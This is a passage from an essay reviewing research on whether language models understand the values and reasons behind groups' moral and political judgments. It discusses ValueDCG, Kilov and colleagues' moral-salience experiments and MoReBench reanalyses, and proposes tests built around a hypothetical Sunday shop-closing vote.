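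On other questions the claims did conflict, but the models couldn't work out which one mattered to the person. One respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education, agreed that university is more important for a boy than for a girl. The model's claim for men was that boys benefit more because of society's expectations of them, but its claim for people with his education was that university matters equally for both sexes, and it answered "disagree". Those facts about him are weak evidence of what any one man thinks, so a person who knew only them could easily have made the same mistake. Yu and colleagues also didn't compare the claims with reasons that people in these groups give, so a claim could have been a stereotype even when the answer was right. They didn't test reasoning models, which might handle conflicting claims better.

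A model may also link a group to its usual verdict easily but have difficulty linking it to its reasons. The difference shows when a prompt pairs a group with a verdict it doesn't usually reach. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) uses such a prompt, although the prompt's purpose is to produce arguments for an experiment. The prompt asks for arguments from five ideological positions and fixes in advance whether each must agree or disagree with a statement. The ideology determines only the reasoning, and the model must not borrow another ideology's usual argument when the combination is surprising.

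A researcher could use a similar prompt to test explanations, asking for the case for Sunday opening that would most appeal to the town that cares about workers. A model that had learned the town's reason might suggest letting staff choose their own day off. One that had only learned to associate the town with Sunday closing might instead offer an argument about profits and consumer choice, which would not persuade these voters.

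### Knowing what and knowing why

In *ValueDCG* (2023), Zhang, Bai and colleagues try to measure the difference between identifying a value and explaining it. They took short texts that people had labeled according to whether they express a value such as security, tradition or power. To test "know what", they asked a model for the label. To test "know why", they gave the model the correct label and asked it to

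- explain why the text fits the value;
- change the text so that it expresses the opposite value;
- describe a different interpretation and argue against it.

GPT-4o graded these explanations from 1 to 5, and its grades broadly agreed with those of ten human annotators. The final score is the gap between the two abilities,

$$Q_{\text{gap}} = |Q_{\text{what}} - Q_{\text{why}}|,$$

with both on a scale from 0 to 100.

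The four models were versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. From the smallest Llama 2 model to the largest, the average share of correct labels rose from 45.3% to 51.5%, the explanation score rose from 67.2 to 71.8, and the average gap grew from 23.4 to 26.0. The largest model did better than the smallest at both tasks, so it doesn't follow that larger models understand values less well, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. They also warn that the two scores are distributed differently and shouldn't be compared within a single model, which makes the gap hard to interpret.

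Some individual results are still worrying. On texts about security, the largest model chose the correct label from three options 14.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When it was given the correct label, its explanations for the same value scored 70, so it could write a respectable explanation for a classification it usually got wrong by itself.

One explanation that Zhang and colleagues show to their annotators has a related fault. The text is about someone telling her mother not to use weed while looking after a young child, and its value label is power. The explanation sounds sensible, but it is about responsible parenting and never mentions power, so it doesn't explain the label.

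The task of changing the text comes closest to testing whether a model can tell which changed fact would change a group's mind. Zhang and colleagues test whether a model can make a text express the opposite value, but not whether the change would affect anyone's judgment. To test the group's reasons in the Sunday example, a researcher would have the model rewrite the example so that the shop has no staff, then ask the voters what they thought.

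### Picking out what matters

The Sunday example makes the task easier than it would be in life, because it mentions only the details that matter. Someone reading the minutes of a real council meeting would have to find them among remarks about parking, a leaking roof and the date of the next meeting. Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can do this when they reason about right and wrong in general. They divided the task into five parts:

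1. identifying the morally relevant features of a situation;
2. weighting them, with weights that add up to 100;
3. giving a reason why each one matters;
4. combining the reasons into a judgment;
5. noticing what further information would help.

In their first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 stories from earlier studies. These stories left out most irrelevant details and used words such as "steal" that show what is at stake. Almost 600 assessors compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each part of the task. Kilov and colleagues turned the choices into a strength $\beta$ for each model, with people at 0, so that

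$$P(\text{assessors prefer the model to people}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}.$$

None of the models did significantly worse than people on any part. Assessors preferred GPT-4o's identification of relevant features to the human one about 58% of the time ($\beta = 0.33$).

In the second experiment, the team used 12 unpublished stories, hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and removed most of the morally loaded words. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a $\beta$ of −0.35, which means assessors preferred its response about 41% of the time. No model differed significantly from people at attaching reasons to the features it had found. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any part.

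The change is clear but not enormous. It could be because the new stories contained more irrelevant detail, or because the models couldn't have seen them during training. The models now have much stronger successors.

The same five tasks could test knowledge of a group if its members set the standard. Townspeople would read the council minutes, mark the details that mattered to them, divide 100 points among those details and explain why each one mattered. The model would then predict what they had marked, so nobody would have to decide whose view of Sunday is right. People in the town that cares about workers would probably mark the shift schedule, which readers in the religious town might pass over.

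Snoswell and two colleagues, who all also worked on the Kilov study, surveyed 69 studies of models' moral competence and found that almost all of them used stories with the relevant features already picked out. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model. Thirty-three of the studies asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the verdict depended on the justification.

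Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that much of this research is too pessimistic. Lazar himself co-authored both the Kilov and the Snoswell papers. He and Zhu reanalyzed MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When models wrote an ordinary analysis, they covered roughly 60–75% of the points. Zhu and Lazar asked them to list the points a good analysis should cover instead. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained 84–89% of the philosophers' points.

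They also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too narrow to be fair requirements. They had models rewrite the 44% of points that broke the benchmark's own rule against such narrowness, and the average score for the original analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3. These results are good evidence that the earlier scores underestimated what models know about moral considerations, although other models did the grading and the rewriting.

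But Zhu and Lazar don't repeat the experiment with buried details. They accept that a model might write excellent lists and still fail in "messier settings" where it has to find what matters by itself. Kilov and colleagues' result therefore still holds for the models they tested, but it's unclear how well newer ones would do.

A long list of reasons is also weaker evidence that a model understands a particular group's values than that it has general moral knowledge. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, produced lists that captured 81% of the philosophers' points, so mentioning the right considerations can't be very difficult. A list of thirty reasons to close shops on Sundays would almost certainly include both tired workers and the Sabbath, but it wouldn't show which reason matters to which town.

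### Connecting explanations with predictions

The facsimile problem applies to reasons as much as to answers. Sermons, party programs and newspaper columns often explain why people believe what they do, and a model can copy those explanations. If it gives the right explanation for the religious town, it may only be repeating what people usually write about religious towns. The explanation is better evidence of understanding if the model's predictions depend on the reason it gives.

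A researcher could check this in four steps. The model first explains the vote. Someone who knows nothing else about the town then reads the explanation and predicts how the town would judge several new cases. The model makes its own predictions about the same cases in a separate conversation, where it can't see its explanation. Finally, the researcher asks the townspeople to judge them. The table shows what might happen when the town that cares about workers considers a shop without staff.

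| Reader's prediction from the explanation | Model's prediction | Town's answer | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it open | Let it open | Let it open | The model gives the right reason and uses it |
| Let it open | Keep it closed | Let it open | The model can state the reason but doesn't apply it |
| Keep it closed | Let it open | Let it open | The model predicts well, but not from the reason it gives |
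| Let it open | Let it open | Keep it closed | The explanation is wrong or incomplete |

One case isn't enough, because a model has an even chance of guessing a yes or no answer correctly. The result has to hold across many cases, including some where the town's reason and the usual party line lead to different answers. The test should also include new details that, according to the model's explanation, wouldn't change people's minds. Otherwise, a model that always predicts a change would seem to understand the town's reasons.

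Separating the explanation from the predictions matters because a model that sees both can make them fit. It could predict the town's answer from a stereotype and then write a reason to match, much as the Llama models wrote explanations for labels Zhang and colleagues gave them. Snoswell and colleagues hold that a justification is valuable only if it expresses considerations the speaker would treat as equally binding in similar cases. The same standard works for explanations of other people. If a model explains the vote by concern for workers, that concern should also affect its predictions about night shifts and public holidays.

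This check also addresses most of the weaknesses of the ideological Turing test. A model could still convince members with a well-written paragraph of slogans, but an outside reader couldn't use that paragraph to make many correct predictions.

### When people don't know their own reasons

All of these tests depend on the townspeople knowing why they voted as they did. Psychologists have long doubted that people know their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments and give whatever explanation seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose based on quality, and nobody mentioned position.

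Jonathan Haidt found something similar in moral judgments. He told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Most people said it was wrong and gave reasons the story had already ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects. When an interviewer pointed this out, many of them ran out of reasons but didn't change their verdict, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

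Brand and colleagues cite research suggesting that people have limited insight into the attitudes they report, and that these attitudes are not very stable. Pace Gallery's *Are you liberal are you sure* describes an experiment in which researchers tricked people into defending political views they had disagreed with. Some participants were surprised to learn that they could think that way. If people can produce reasons for an opinion they don't hold, the reasons they give for their real opinions may not be what led them to those opinions.

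This creates a problem for any test that uses members' words as the correct answer. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their behavior with common ideas about why people act as they do, and found that outsiders asked to guess often gave the same explanations as the people themselves. A model that has learned these ideas could closely match members' stated reasons without having learned what motivates them. The same ideas may have helped the partisans who passed so easily as their opponents.

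Researchers could test separately whether a model predicts the reasons members give and whether it predicts which facts change their answers. Stated reasons matter even if people think of them after deciding, because they can influence later decisions. For example, a town that has defended Sunday closing for years for the sake of its workers may find it hard to vote against a day off for nurses.

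Researchers have to vary the facts of a case to learn which ones change people's answers. Haidt did this in interviews by removing the harm from a story and checking whether people's judgment stayed the same. Researchers can do the same for Sunday closing by asking about the shop without staff. If voters who said they cared about workers still want that shop closed, their stated reason can't be the whole explanation. They may simply like quiet streets, or they may doubt that a shop can run without anyone having to work, so researchers should also ask whether they believe it can.

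A model that explained the vote only by concern for workers would match what these voters say but mispredict what they would do. A better explanation would be that they talk about the workers but would also object to a shop with no workers. Many of the voters might reject that description of themselves, and they would then mark it wrong in a test where members judge the explanations.
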